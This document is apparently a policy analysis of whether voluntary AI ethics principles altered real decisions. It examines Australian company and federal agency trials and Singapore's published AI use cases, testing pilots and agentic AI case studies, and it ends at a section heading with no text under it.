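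Employees told the institute that the process was "absolutely essential" and "great for getting advice". They also said they considered "the creepy factor", meaning how customers would react to a particular use of AI. This may well lead them to drop some ideas before they reach the council, but the case study gives no examples. It also doesn't include the number of use cases the council reviewed, sent back or escalated.

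By May 2026 Telstra had replaced the council. The Human Technology Institute's *Lighthouse Case Study* (2026) reports concerns that the council duplicated other teams' work and couldn't keep up with the number of use cases. Its successor, the AI Risk Oversight Council, meets weekly and has added members who represent employees and customers. It leaves privacy and cyber security reviews to the teams that already handle them and only confirms that the reviews are finished.

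Telstra also abolished its "medium impact" category, so every system is now either high impact, which requires the council's approval, or low impact, which doesn't. The case study doesn't report how many medium-impact systems moved to each category, so it's unclear whether the council now examines more or less of Telstra's AI. A risk team checks the low-impact entries each month.

Telstra now also holds informal discussions of early ideas before the formal meetings that approve finished proposals. This is sensible, because an idea is easier to change than a finished product, but it makes it harder to see what the council does. If the council talks a team out of something, it will probably do so in the informal discussion, and the formal record will contain mostly approvals. Notes from the early discussions would be the best evidence of whether the principles deter bad projects.

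The 2026 case study includes one rule that definitely limited what people could do. Telstra's staff couldn't use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, until they had completed training that included a module on responsible AI. More than 18,000 completed it. The rule is still an added procedure rather than a restriction, because anyone could gain access by finishing the training.

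Neither case study reports a use case that Telstra refused or reworked. Telstra's own account, *Building Trust in the Age of AI*, says that while the company was developing its customer chatbot, staff examined what data the chatbot would use and what would happen if a customer was vulnerable. It doesn't say whether the answers led them to change anything.

### Could the trial have revealed a stopped project?

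None of the published accounts describes a project that a company stopped or restricted because of the principles. The trial's design allowed companies to report such a result. The Australian Government's announcement didn't require them to launch what they tested, and NAB's tool had not yet gone live when its case study appeared.

But this was never likely, because the companies chose the systems, and they chose ones they expected to work and were happy to discuss in public. NAB's case study calls its tool "a fairly low-risk use of AI", and IAG's staff call theirs "benign". NAB had halted an earlier project, which used facial recognition on a cash machine, but its case study was about the tool that succeeded.

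The principles were also undemanding. In 2021 the digital economy minister, Jane Hume, said they contained nothing "particularly onerous", according to InnovationAus. Hume meant this as a reason for companies to adopt them voluntarily, but it also suggests that few companies would cancel projects because of them.

The trial was also too small to show whether AI principles stop projects. NAB, Commonwealth Bank and IAG each described one system, and Telstra tested two. Even if the principles stopped one project in twenty, which would be a substantial effect, five projects picked at random would have a 77% chance of including no stops, and these five were not picked at random. Telstra could provide better evidence than the whole trial did by publishing how many use cases its company-wide council had reviewed, changed and refused. If the council had reviewed 100, the same rate would give less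 than a 1% chance of no stops.

Even then, a count of refusals would need to include the reasons for them. In workshops in late 2021 and early 2022, CEDA found that some organisations with little experience of AI tended to reject it by default, to avoid any risk. Without the reasons, readers could easily mistake such refusals for decisions based on ethical principles.

| Company | What it tested | What it reported | Place on the scale | Did the choice predate the trial? | Conflict with a commercial aim? |
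|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAB | Face matching from OCR Labs | Sent failed matches to a banker; merged ethics processes | Procedure added; change to the tool unknown | Unknown | None reported |
| Commonwealth Bank | Bill Sense | Checked the feature against all eight principles | Described only | The controls did | None reported |
| IAG | Total-loss warnings | Kept the model out of claims decisions; set a high threshold | Unknown; altered if it had planned a lower threshold | Its own ethics process appears to | Slight, because it sent fewer messages |
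| Telstra, 2021 | Two AI systems | Wrote supplier standards and an AI policy | Procedure added | The risk council did | None reported |
| Telstra, 2024 and 2026 | Later reviews of high-impact use cases | Redesigned its council; no refusals or reworked use cases reported | Procedure added | The register and reviews may have | None reported |
| Microsoft | No system named | Described its internal governance | Procedure added, if it dates from the trial | Unknown | None reported |
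| Flamingo AI | No system named | Nothing reported | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

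## Australia's trial with 21 government agencies, 2024

The trial with federal agencies collected participants' own answers about whether anything changed, which are missing from the published record of the company trial. After each assessment, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) asked whether completing it had led to "any changes in your AI project or use case". In the published results, 41% answered yes, 50% no and 9% "not applicable".

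According to *Context, data and rationale*, the DTA mainly wanted to know whether its draft form was practical and usable, so it studied how officials completed the assessments rather than what they wrote in them. The question about changes was one of 17 in the survey. The DTA left the answers out of its key insights and published them as one row in a table.

### How officials filled in the form

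A government taskforce with staff from 12 agencies drafted the form, which had 11 sections. The DTA meant it for AI projects that had gone beyond early experiments and met at least one of several conditions, such as costing more than $10 million, materially influencing decisions, or producing content that could reach the public without human review.

An assessing officer described the project, its purpose and its expected benefits in the first two sections. Section 3 was the threshold check, where the officer rated the likelihood and consequences of nine risks. The DTA's *3. Threshold assessment* lists these risks, which include unfair discrimination, privacy problems and damage to public confidence in the government. The scale was fairly strict, because only six of the 25 possible combinations of likelihood and consequence counted as low. Even a risk with minor consequences counted as medium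 if it was "possible".

As with the current form, the assessment could end there if every rating was low and an executive agreed. If any rating was medium or high, the officer had to complete the other eight sections, drop the project, or change its scope, function or safeguards until every rating was low.

In sections 4 to 10, officials worked through the AI principles. For example, they had to explain how they would define and measure fairness, and how people could challenge the system's decisions. The DTA's *11. Internal review and next steps* then required input from people outside the team. A lawyer had to state whether the project met legal requirements. A governance body inside the agency could accept medium risks, recommend safeguards, or recommend that the project not proceed. If a high risk remained, the agency had to consider an external review, but it could choose which of the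 reviewer's recommendations to follow.

### What the agencies completed

The agencies reported 43 assessments. Of these, 22 ended at the threshold and 14 went further. Agencies didn't specify the type of the other seven. Two of the 43 had a high-risk rating. Ten agencies reported one assessment each, one reported none, and the two with the most reported 13 between them. Most of the projects were at an early stage and involved little risk.

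Agencies did some of the 14 longer assessments as exercises. Emails released by the DTA show that it encouraged agencies to try the whole form on low-risk projects, or even on a hypothetical one.

Sixteen agencies sent in 23 surveys, 13 about threshold assessments and ten about longer ones. The DTA labels its table of answers as covering all 23, but the percentages fit 22. The table's figure of 41% matches nine yes answers out of 22, whereas nine out of 23 would be 39% and ten would be 43%. In one of the DTA's charts, 65% of 23 surveys reported a risk that existing processes would have missed, with one person not responding. The table gives 68% for the same question. Both figures correspond to 15 people, out of 23 in the chart and 22 in the table, so the table seems to leave one survey out.

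The following counts convert the DTA's percentages on that basis.

| Question | Yes | No | Not applicable or not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an approver request further information? | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Did the team need specialist expertise? | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Did the form help identify risks that existing processes would have missed? | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| Did it help manage risks that existing processes would not have? | 11 | 9 | 2 |
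| Did the assessment lead to any changes in the project? | 9 | 11 | 2 |

### How many projects changed

Nine yes answers out of 22 leave a lot of uncertainty. If the surveys were a random sample from a much larger set of assessments, the 95% confidence interval for the share that led to a change would run from about 23% to 61%. (This uses the Wilson method, which works better for small samples than the usual textbook formula.) But the agencies volunteered and mostly chose easy projects, and some sent more than one survey, so the interval is a poor guide to what would happen across the whole government.

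In the pilot itself, roughly 21% to 70% of the 43 assessments changed something. The lower figure (nine assessments) assumes that none of those missing from the table led to a change, and the higher figure (30) assumes that all of them did. The range is approximate because some agencies used a single survey to cover several similar assessments. Even 21% would be impressive for a voluntary form that nearly 90% of respondents said they had completed within five working days, if the changes were real and of some importance.

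Respondents don't seem to have flattered the DTA much, although they had some reason to, since it had asked for their names and would be dealing with them again. Half said the assessment had changed nothing, and nobody gave it the top mark for usefulness. This makes the nine yes answers more believable.

The figure could also understate the form's effect in ordinary use. Low-risk projects have little to fix and hypothetical ones have nothing to change, which might explain the two "not applicable" answers. But projects are easier to change early on, so the form might lead to fewer changes if teams completed it later.

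The DTA doesn't report how many of the nine answers came from short assessments and how many from long ones. The detailed questions about the AI principles were probably useful if most of the answers came from teams that had worked through the sections on fairness, contestability and so on. But if most came from teams that stopped at section 3, nine quick questions about risk may have been enough.

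### What the teams might have changed

The DTA's report doesn't describe any of the changes, and its two appendices only list the agencies and reprint the survey. Anyone who answered yes was supposed to "briefly explain" (*Appendix B*), so the DTA presumably holds several short explanations. Publishing them without identifying details would be an easy way to improve this evidence.

Without them, a yes could mean that a team removed sensitive data from its system, which would count as "altered" on the outcome scale, or that it wrote a monitoring plan, which would count only as "procedure added". The nine answers therefore can't all count as changed decisions yet.

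The DTA's main finding, that the form helped people identify risks, does not show that the form changed their decisions. Teams reported a newly identified risk in fifteen surveys but a change to the project in only nine, so at least six teams found a new risk without reporting a change. Some of those teams may have been right to change nothing, if the risk was small or their existing plans already dealt with it.

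This survey is better evidence of what caused the changes than anything from the company trial, because the DTA asked specifically about changes that the assessment had led to, and no rule required agencies to complete the assessment at the time. But the form combined AI principles with ordinary questions about security, law and reputation. A team that tightened its security because of the form would correctly answer yes, even though the fairness principle played no part. When the DTA (2025) released the pilot report in November 2025, it mentioned that the newly identified risks included some relating to fairness, transparency and explainability. The principles therefore probably contributed to some of what teams noticed, although the DTA doesn't connect those risks to particular changes.

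The survey did not offer stopping the project as a separate answer. A team that had abandoned its project could have answered yes and explained, but it might well not have bothered to finish the assessment or send a survey. In an email to the Australian Taxation Office that the DTA (2025) released, an official noted, without giving a reason, that the office had planned two assessments and completed only one. Lack of time is the obvious guess, since agencies complained about it throughout the pilot, but the project could also have been cancelled halfway through.

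### Why the power to refuse was barely tested

A lawyer or a governance body could have held up a risky project, but none of the 14 longer assessments was finished during the pilot. None completed the legal review, and the handful that went to a governance body did not obtain its approval in time. We therefore don't know how often these reviewers would have said no.

The main problem was the schedule. The DTA extended the planned two-month pilot to three months, but legal teams usually need at least several weeks to give advice, and some would have had to pay for outside lawyers.

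Some lawyers also disliked having to certify on the form that a project met "all legal requirements". In the emails released by the DTA, Services Australia, which runs welfare payments, said it was unclear what this meant. Its lawyers could give advice, but whether the project stayed lawful would depend on how well other staff followed it. Services Australia preferred to ask whether the team had obtained legal advice and acted on it. This is a reasonable position for a lawyer, but it means that someone who could have blocked a project at this step would only describe what the team had done.

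The executives who approved low-risk projects provide the only real evidence about reviewers. Half of the surveys recorded that they had asked for more information, so they weren't all signing without reading. According to the DTA, getting approval from a chief information officer was fairly straightforward, while policy or business executives needed more time and briefing. That might mean the latter were more sceptical, or only that they knew less about AI.

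The DTA concluded that two high-risk assessments were not strong evidence for setting up a central body to oversee such projects. But a pilot in which agencies mostly tested easy projects was unlikely to provide that evidence. A central AI Review Committee nevertheless now exists, and Poole (2026), a deputy chief executive of the DTA, announced in a July speech that it had held its first meeting. The committee advises on the most sensitive or high-risk systems before they go live, but agencies don't have to follow its advice.

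If agencies abandoned any projects, they are more likely to have done so before the assessment began. Participants told the DTA that their agencies were reluctant to pursue riskier uses of AI because of limited resources, uncertainty about governance, and fear of harm or a damaged reputation. Only the fear of harm is close to an ethical principle, so this reluctance only partly matches the deterrent effect that defenders of AI principles describe.

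The DTA sees some of this caution as a missed opportunity and hopes that a clear assessment will give agencies the confidence to attempt more. If the DTA is right, the form's biggest effect could be on projects that go ahead because of it, which a survey of whether projects changed would not capture.

### How a project could leave at the threshold

The DTA told officers to rate each risk after taking account of safeguards, including those they had planned but not yet built. Suppose an agency wants software to decide which letters from the public are urgent. An officer thinks it is "possible" that the software will disadvantage people who write poor English, with "moderate" consequences, which makes the risk medium. The team then promises that an employee will check every letter the software marks as not urgent. The officer now rates the problem as "rare", and the risk falls to low. If the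 other eight ratings are also low, the assessment can end at section 3.

If the team hadn't planned for anyone to check the letters, and the employee really does check them, the form succeeded in changing the design. But if the employee is too busy and approves whatever the software suggests, the agency has skipped eight sections of questions by promising a check that doesn't happen. Both projects would appear in the results as low-risk assessments that ended at the threshold.

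Officers also had to judge how well each safeguard would work, often before anyone had tested it. People found the risk assessment the hardest part of the form, and respondents named it as a challenge in 43% of the surveys. The DTA reports that less experienced officers tended to underrate or overlook risks, and accepts that this may be one reason so few projects went on to the longer assessment. Some of the 22 that ended early may therefore have been riskier than they were rated.

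### The revised form

The DTA published a new version, with 12 sections, in December 2025. The DTA's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) fixes the problem with the threshold by having officers rate the risk before adding any new safeguards. The highest single rating becomes the rating for the whole project. In the example above, the agency could no longer avoid the full assessment by promising to check the letters. It would have to complete the assessment, drop the project, or change what the software does.

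The later stages of the form have become less demanding, however.

| | Pilot form, 2024 | Revised form, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating used at the threshold | After existing and planned safeguards | Before any new safeguards |
| Ways to bring the rating down to low | Change the scope, function or safeguards | Change the scope or function |
| Legal review | A lawyer states whether the project meets legal requirements | The team records relevant laws and whether it sought legal advice |
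| Review by a governance body | Required for every full assessment | Required for high-risk projects, though a senior executive can govern them instead |

More projects should now have to complete the full assessment, but a medium-risk project can do so without a lawyer's approval or a governance body's review. The pilot had failed to test these parts of the form, so the DTA had little evidence about whether they would have stopped any projects. It changed the legal section because agencies found it hard to complete. That is a good practical reason, but it doesn't show how useful the section would have been.

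The guidance recommends that teams record how they used expert advice and "any resulting changes to the AI system or its deployment", which could make those changes easier to trace.

### What agencies now have to do

The assessment is now compulsory for projects covered by the government's updated AI policy. According to the DTA's *Implementation* (2025), the policy applies to most federal departments and agencies but exempts defence and the intelligence agencies. The conditions for coverage are similar to those in the pilot, except that high cost is no longer one of them and the use of personal or sensitive data now is.

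The DTA's *AI use case impact assessment* requires agencies to start the assessment while designing a system, and to finish it and apply any agreed safeguards before the system goes live. This improves on the pilot, where a team could run out of time for the assessment and carry on anyway. Agencies can use their own process if it includes everything in the DTA's form and rates risks at least as highly.

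The DTA (2026) set the first of the policy's new requirements for 15 June 2026 and the rest for December. The deadline for starting assessments of new systems hasn't passed as of early December 2026, so it is too soon to judge compliance with that rule. Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to assess their remaining existing systems.

### Early signs of compliance

Since February 2025, most federal agencies have had to publish a statement about how they use AI, an older and easier requirement that gives some idea of what to expect. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, searched for these statements about six months after the deadline and collected 110. They found none for 30 government bodies that might have been covered, although the DTA considered 92 agencies to be covered and compliant. Nineteen statements repeated or paraphrased the official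 instructions without adding real information. At the time, the policy set no consequences for failing to comply.

If some agencies copied the instructions into a short public statement, some will probably do the same in a 12-section form that few outsiders will read.

Several agencies have at least started to build the procedures they need, according to the APS AI Tracker, a website that uses AI models to summarise changes in these statements. By March 2026 the corporate regulator had a register of its AI projects, a board that approves them, and an assessment process that includes the DTA's form, according to the tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission*. The welfare policy department was slower, with most of the policy's requirements listed as "in development" in February, according to the tracker's *Department of Social Services*. By July the department described its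 register and related measures as "substantially implemented", though the site still lists the register as planned.

The media regulator's changes are harder to interpret. The APS AI Tracker's *Australian Communications and Media Authority* reports that in June 2026 the regulator removed a commitment to regular committee reviews of medium- and high-risk projects. Its new statement refers to periodic monitoring and a power to pause or stop systems. That power could matter more than regular reviews, but only if someone is willing to use it.

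A register can also be incomplete. In New South Wales, where the state government has its own rules, auditors found that all ten agencies they examined kept an AI register. Only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*.

Poole made much the same point to the chairs of agencies' audit committees about the Tax Office, which had taken part in the 2024 pilot. Auditors found the office's AI governance only partly effective, even though the office was ahead of most agencies. Poole said the lesson was that an agency can have a framework without having evidence that it works.

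The new reporting rules will do little to close that gap for stopped projects. Agencies don't have to tell the DTA about a high-risk project until they have decided to deploy it. If a team cancels a project because of what its assessment found, the agency's accountable official should know, but the DTA may never find out.

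## Singapore's published use cases and testing pilots

The PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases* describes how organisations in Singapore used AI. The first volume, from January 2020, covers eight organisations in detail, and a second volume later that year added eight more. The compendium includes details such as which algorithm a polytechnic chose for sorting applications, but hardly ever describes what an organisation had intended to do before it consulted Singapore's framework, so readers can rarely tell whether the framework changed a project. Australia's agencies did report whether their projects changed, but didn't describe the projects.

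### The 16 cases on the outcome scale

Of the 16 organisations, Google restricted its system and IBM changed how it used its system, though IBM's change reduced human oversight. Eleven others added procedures, and three only described what they were doing.

This scoring is generous because it counts a committee, role or review as "procedure added" whenever an organisation reports having one for its AI, even if there is no evidence of when it began or whether Singapore's framework prompted it.

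| Organisation | What the AI does | Human involvement | What the organisation reported | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callsign | Checks users' identities | Over the loop; clients can adjust it | An approval process and a data committee | Procedure added |
| DBS Bank | Filters money-laundering alerts | Over the loop | A committee on responsible data use | Procedure added |
| HSBC | Scores loan applicants | In the loop | Extended its model-risk rules to AI | Procedure added |
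| MSD | Predicts which employees may leave | In the loop | An AI ethics role; left out gender and ethnicity | Procedure added; change to the model unknown |
| Ngee Ann Polytechnic | Shortlists applicants | Over the loop | Lecturers review applicants the software passes over | Procedure added; change to the tool unknown |
| Omada Health | Suggests messages for health coaches to send | In the loop | A risk committee and a data governance group | Procedure added |
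| UCARE.AI | Predicts hospital bills | Not stated | Medical advisers check the model's output before release | Procedure added |
| Visa | Predicts which cards people will use for travel | Over the loop | A governance structure and staff training | Procedure added |
| City of Darwin | Counts people and vehicles on camera | In the loop | Tried Singapore's self-assessment guide | Procedure added |
| Google | Recognises celebrities in video | Left to customers | A fixed list of faces and vetted customers | Restricted |
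| Microsoft | Runs chatbots | Depends on the task | An advisory committee and a responsible-AI office | Procedure added |
| TAIGER | Extracts information from documents | In the loop, then over it | New roles and a four-step approval process | Procedure added |
| IBM | Flags risky batches of hardware | In the loop, then over it | Engineers stopped reviewing low-risk batches | Altered, towards less oversight |
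| RenalTeam | Predicts which dialysis patients will need hospital | In the loop | Nurses make the final decision | Described only |
| Sompo | Flags suspicious insurance claims | Over the loop | Investigators review high-risk claims | Described only |
| VersaFleet | Plans delivery routes | Users can override it | Received a prototype | Described only |

The two volumes mention one AI system that a company withdrew, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Microsoft presents as a lesson about bias. Microsoft took Tay offline in 2016, soon after launch, because users had quickly taught it to behave badly. This was about three years before Singapore had a framework, so it isn't evidence that the framework stops projects.

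Timing is a problem for some of the other cases too. UCARE.AI's bill predictor had been running in four hospitals since November 2018, and the first edition of the framework came out in January 2019. The framework could have influenced later updates but not the launch, unless the company had worked from an early draft. RenalTeam's project probably began before the framework as well, because projects of its kind took nine to 18 months and RenalTeam passed further development to an associated company in July 2019.

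### Ngee Ann Polytechnic and its lecturers

Ngee Ann Polytechnic admits some students before they receive their final grades. Staff at three of its schools used to spend 470 hours a year reading more than 4,000 applications to decide whom to interview. In July 2019 the polytechnic piloted a program called EVA, which reviewed the applications in two hours and selected applicants for interview. Lecturers then read the applications of everyone EVA had not selected, and could still invite them.

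According to the PDPC, the effect on rejected students "played a huge part" in the decision not to replace manual review completely. After counting the lecturers' reading, EVA saved the schools 135 hours, reducing the process from 470 hours to about 335. Full automation could have saved nearly all of the 470 hours. Few of the other case studies contain enough information to estimate how much time or money a safeguard required.

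But the polytechnic had another good reason to keep its lecturers involved, because EVA was only 76% accurate. Most admissions offices, with or without AI principles, would hesitate to let a program reject people by itself if it was wrong about one applicant in four. The 76% is also hard to interpret, because EVA seems to have learned from past shortlisting decisions and the polytechnic doesn't report what share of applicants staff used to shortlist. If staff had turned down three quarters of them, a program that rejected everyone would have been 75% accurate.

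There is also no record that the polytechnic ever planned to let EVA reject applicants without a check. The most useful missing number is how many applicants the lecturers invited after EVA had passed them over. If they invited 300, the review changed the outcome for many students, but if they invited three, either EVA was better than its accuracy suggests or the lecturers were mostly approving its choices.

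### Why organisations kept or reduced human review

Human review is the most common safeguard in the two volumes, but the framework is often not the best explanation for it. HSBC uses a neural network to sort loan applicants into risk tiers. Employees then consider the score alongside the applicant's debts and credit history before they approve or decline a loan. The reviewers and documents that govern the model are part of a system that HSBC based on US bank supervisors' guidance from 2011, eight years before Singapore's framework.

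The PDPC attributes HSBC's cautious approach to its large customer base and "strong regulatory scrutiny". HSBC also says AI governance enhanced processes it already had. The bank would probably have kept employees in charge of loans even if Singapore had never written a framework.

HSBC's case also shows that the PDPC's standard for including an organisation was low. HSBC was still only planning to tell customers when it used AI, yet the PDPC introduces the organisations as having implemented or aligned their practices with "all sections" of the framework, which include communication with customers.

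IBM reduced human review as its project went on. Its engineers used to assess the quality of each batch of hardware by hand. AI Singapore, a national programme that builds AI with companies, developed a model to rate the batches, and at first the engineers checked every rating. The two organisations later agreed that engineers would check only the batches the model flagged as high-risk, because the model was meant to save time. The model reduced a 30-minute task to a few minutes.

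This may well have been a sensible decision, since the model's ratings were 85% consistent with actual defect rates, above the 80% that IBM had specified. But nobody now reviews a defective batch that the model wrongly rates as low-risk, and the PDPC doesn't report how often it makes that mistake. IBM reportedly prefers false alarms to releasing defective products, which would justify setting the model to flag more batches but doesn't justify leaving the rest unchecked.

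IBM's case counts as "altered" only if the company hadn't planned the second phase from the start. TAIGER routinely has a person check everything at first and relaxes this later, so IBM may have followed a common pattern. Singapore's framework lets an organisation choose its level of oversight according to the risk. IBM's process was consistent with the framework both while engineers checked every batch and after they stopped, so the framework didn't determine which design to use.

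DBS and Sompo also reduced how much work people check. DBS staff no longer review alerts that the software rates as very likely to be false. Sompo's employees used to review every claim, but the company now immediately pays those that the software rates as safe. Both companies call this human-over-the-loop, although no person looks at these cases before the software closes them. "Human oversight" in a case study can therefore mean less human review than there was before the AI.

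Cost and practicality also influenced these choices. Visa considered it infeasible to review forecasts for millions of cards by hand. Callsign lists its clients' operating costs among the reasons a bank might choose less human involvement. These are legitimate considerations, and the framework itself accepts that feasibility matters, but acting on them is different from following a principle that makes a company do something it would rather not do.

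### Google's celebrity recognition tool

Google provides the strongest example of a changed decision in either volume. Its tool helps media companies search their archives by identifying famous people in films, programmes and sports broadcasts. The same technology could obviously help someone track private individuals, so Google limited it in several ways:

- It recognises only a list of several thousand celebrities, mainly professional actors and athletes.
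- Customers can't add anyone to the list, even for private use.
- Google reviews each customer by hand, and accepts only established media or entertainment companies, or their partners, for approved uses.
- Celebrities can opt out.

Google acknowledges that these constraints make the tool less flexible, and gives an ethical reason for accepting them, which is to reduce the risk of misuse for surveillance. The constraints presumably cost it some sales to customers outside the media industry.

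Google also changed the tool after testing it for bias. It found that error rates differed between skin tones, and traced part of the difference to incorrect skin-tone labels in its benchmark data. It switched to a scale that dermatologists use and labelled some images by hand, which narrowed the gap. Some of the apparent bias was therefore a measurement problem, which Google would not have discovered without looking for differences between groups.

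Little of this can be credited to Singapore's framework. Google reviewed the tool under its own 2018 principles, which it revised in 2025. It also consulted Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that works on human rights, and accepted its recommendations on testing, the celebrity list and customer vetting.

The effects of the principles, the outside advice and Google's concern for its reputation are hard to separate. A scandal about facial recognition could have cost the company far more than it would have earned from a less restricted tool. Seeing Google's design from before the human-rights review would help a lot, because it would show which limits the company had already planned.

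### Darwin's cameras

Darwin, in northern Australia, installed 138 new cameras in its city centre as part of a A$10 million project. Software counts pedestrians and records vehicles' type, colour and speed, and council staff review its reports. The city used Singapore's framework and piloted the accompanying self-assessment guide, which organisations use to compare their practices with the framework.

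According to the PDPC, facial recognition "is not available" in the software. An independent privacy consultant confirmed in December 2019 that Darwin didn't use it. But buying software without the feature doesn't necessarily mean the city rejected it. The case would count as a restriction if Darwin had considered facial recognition and decided against it because of the assessment, but nothing in its account suggests this.

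The statement also applied only to the software Darwin was using in 2020. It didn't rule out facial recognition in later contracts, and it didn't cover the police, who could obtain footage in which people are identifiable. A written rule against facial recognition, with a date and a reason, would have been much better evidence of a changed decision.

Darwin says the framework gave it a detailed understanding of the risks, but doesn't name a risk that led it to change the cameras or the software. The most concrete result it reports is a plan for a website with a short questionnaire to help other local governments judge whether they are ready for AI. The website might be useful to them, but it would be a new procedure rather than a changed decision.

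### Why the Compendium contains almost no failures

The PDPC openly chose successful cases. It introduces the organisations in both volumes as having "effectively put in place accountable AI governance practices" and as benefiting from AI. The second volume adds four projects by AI Singapore, whose models "exceeded the companies' expectations and were eventually adapted or deployed". A project cancelled on ethical grounds would be unlikely to fit that description.

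VersaFleet, one of the four, doesn't quite meet the criterion either. It had received a prototype of its route planner and hoped to refine it for "potential deployment". So the selection was not perfectly strict, but the exception was a promising prototype that nobody had abandoned.

Organisations also had commercial reasons to take part. The PDPC told them that responsible practices would help them stand out and build trust with customers. TAIGER says its practices have helped it win contracts from competitors, so its new procedures may have earned it more than they cost.

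### AI Singapore's four-stage review

AI Singapore probably holds better evidence than the Compendium does, because it reviews projects before anyone builds them. Under its 100 Experiments programme, which began in October 2017, companies propose problems that no product on the market can solve. AI Singapore's engineers help to build a solution, and each company contributes half the resources. Every proposal goes through four stages:

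1. Engineers and business staff judge whether AI would be worth more than a simpler approach, such as ordinary data analysis.
2. Engineers check whether the company has enough good data.
3. Engineers and the company write a joint technical proposal and assess it against AI Singapore's governance and ethics protocols, which cover unlawful and unethical uses.
4. A committee of engineering heads, which meets weekly, reviews the application.

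A management committee then votes on the project.

By the time of the second volume, AI Singapore had spoken to over 260 companies to understand their needs and had started over 50 projects. Some of the other 210 or so companies may never have proposed anything, or may still have been waiting for a decision, so they can't all be counted as rejections.

The PDPC doesn't say how many proposals were rejected at each stage, which would be far more informative. A rejection at the first stage means AI wasn't worth the money, and one at the second means the data was poor. Only the third stage is mainly about ethics. Suppose 80 proposals reached it. If AI Singapore turned down eight of them, its protocols would be stopping one project in ten, which is a large effect for a set of principles. If it turned down none, the true rejection rate would probably be below about 4%.

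These figures would still need careful interpretation, because the ethical check comes after the checks on value and data. A project that was both unethical and short of data would count as a data failure. The ethical check could also work without rejecting anything, because the engineers write the proposal with the company and can remove an objectionable feature. AI Singapore would therefore need to count the proposals it revised for ethical reasons as well as those it refused.

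The assessors also had some interest in approving the systems. AI Singapore's engineers carried out the ethical assessment together with the company that wanted the system, and engineering managers made up the committee at the next stage. They may have been conscientious, but published rejections would make it easier to believe that the review affected decisions.

### From principles to technical tests

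Singapore's later pilots focused more on testing software than on describing how an organisation governs it. Testing could produce better evidence, because it can reveal a specific fault and a reader can then check whether anyone fixed it.

The first testing pilot was for the AI Verify toolkit. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that the toolkit's international pilot, from May 2022, "attracted the interest of" more than 50 companies, including Dell, Hitachi and IBM. Interest is a weak measure of participation, since a company could be interested without completing a test. IMDA had developed the toolkit in consultation with companies including DBS, Google, Microsoft and UCARE.AI, all of which had appeared in the Compendium. As with Telstra in Australia, some of the companies presented as examples of good practice also helped to define it.

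The Global AI Assurance Pilot, launched in February 2025, had a better design. It matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The foundation's brochure, *Technical testing of GenAI applications across industries* (2025), lists applications including an airport assistant, a tool that summarises medical reports and a chatbot for a bank's employees.

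The AI Verify Foundation required an outside organisation to do the testing, a clear improvement on the Compendium, where companies mostly assessed themselves. The testers also had to examine the whole application, not just the language model inside it. A hospital's tool, for example, might use an excellent model and still fail because it retrieves the wrong patient's records.

But the foundation also required applications to be "live or intended to go-live", and excluded proofs of concept. That was reasonable for a pilot about testing real products, but it left out early projects, which are the easiest to abandon. The rules made a changed decision less likely, though still possible, because an application about to launch could be delayed or cancelled.

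The pilot aimed to develop norms for testing, lay the foundations for a market in outside testing, and inform the design of testing tools. It did not aim to find out whether test results change decisions. The pilot was also short. The foundation released the findings on 29 May 2025, according to its *AI Assurance Roundtable* page, less than four months after the pilot's launch. That was too soon to distinguish a company that had postponed its product for a year because of a bad result from one that hadn't released its product yet.

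Testing also requires human judgment. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, from Singapore's Economic Development Board, reports that the pilot found human experts essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results. If a medical tool makes an error in 2% of its summaries, someone has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. A safety principle could strongly influence that decision, or the company could set the limit just above its product's error rate.

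The pilot led to a voluntary starter kit for testing. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the kit initially covered four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to attack. Fairness between groups was not a separate item, so a company could do well on the tests without making the comparison that led Google to examine its skin-tone labels.

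### The case studies on AI agents

The May update to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) added 14 case studies from organisations and an example of IMDA's own. These are often more specific than the Compendium about what a system isn't allowed to do.

Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, replaced its software for handling internal IT requests with an AI agent. Before launch, the company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as changes to security settings.

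The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts AI agents into five levels of independence. It is holding back the higher levels until it has built software that enforces its rules while an agent is running. None of the other case studies comes as close to describing a delayed launch. By default, MSD also confines outside suppliers' agents to the suppliers' own platforms, which probably makes some of those agents less useful.

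Both companies accepted real limits on their agents, though we don't know whether either had planned to give them more freedom. Both also had strong practical reasons for caution. An agent that breaks a company's security settings mainly harms that company, so Dayos would have wanted a limit like this even without a framework.

In October 2025, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began by letting only its own employees use its AI coding assistants, only on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. These limits predate the agentic framework by three months, so the framework can't explain them. GovTech planned to extend the assistants to other agencies and later to contractors. It also found that constant requests for approval were tiring its staff, so, like IBM, it changed its design to ask for fewer approvals. It let the assistants run some commands without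 asking, in a sealed-off environment that provided some protection.

IMDA's framework recommends tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to decide, which is a good way to check whether they actually review what they approve. Reviewers who approve everything within two seconds are probably not reviewing it. Several case studies describe people who approve an agent's work, including bankers at OCBC and recruiters who use X0PA's software, but none reports how often these people overruled the agent.

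IMDA is more willing to advise against a use of AI in its guidance on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) applies the framework to the software, which had few security controls at launch. It recommends that organisations avoid using OpenClaw unmodified in critical systems or installing it on work devices that hold sensitive data. An organisation that took this advice would have restricted its plans because of the framework. IMDA could ask for such examples when it next collects case studies.

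### Did tests change more than principles did?

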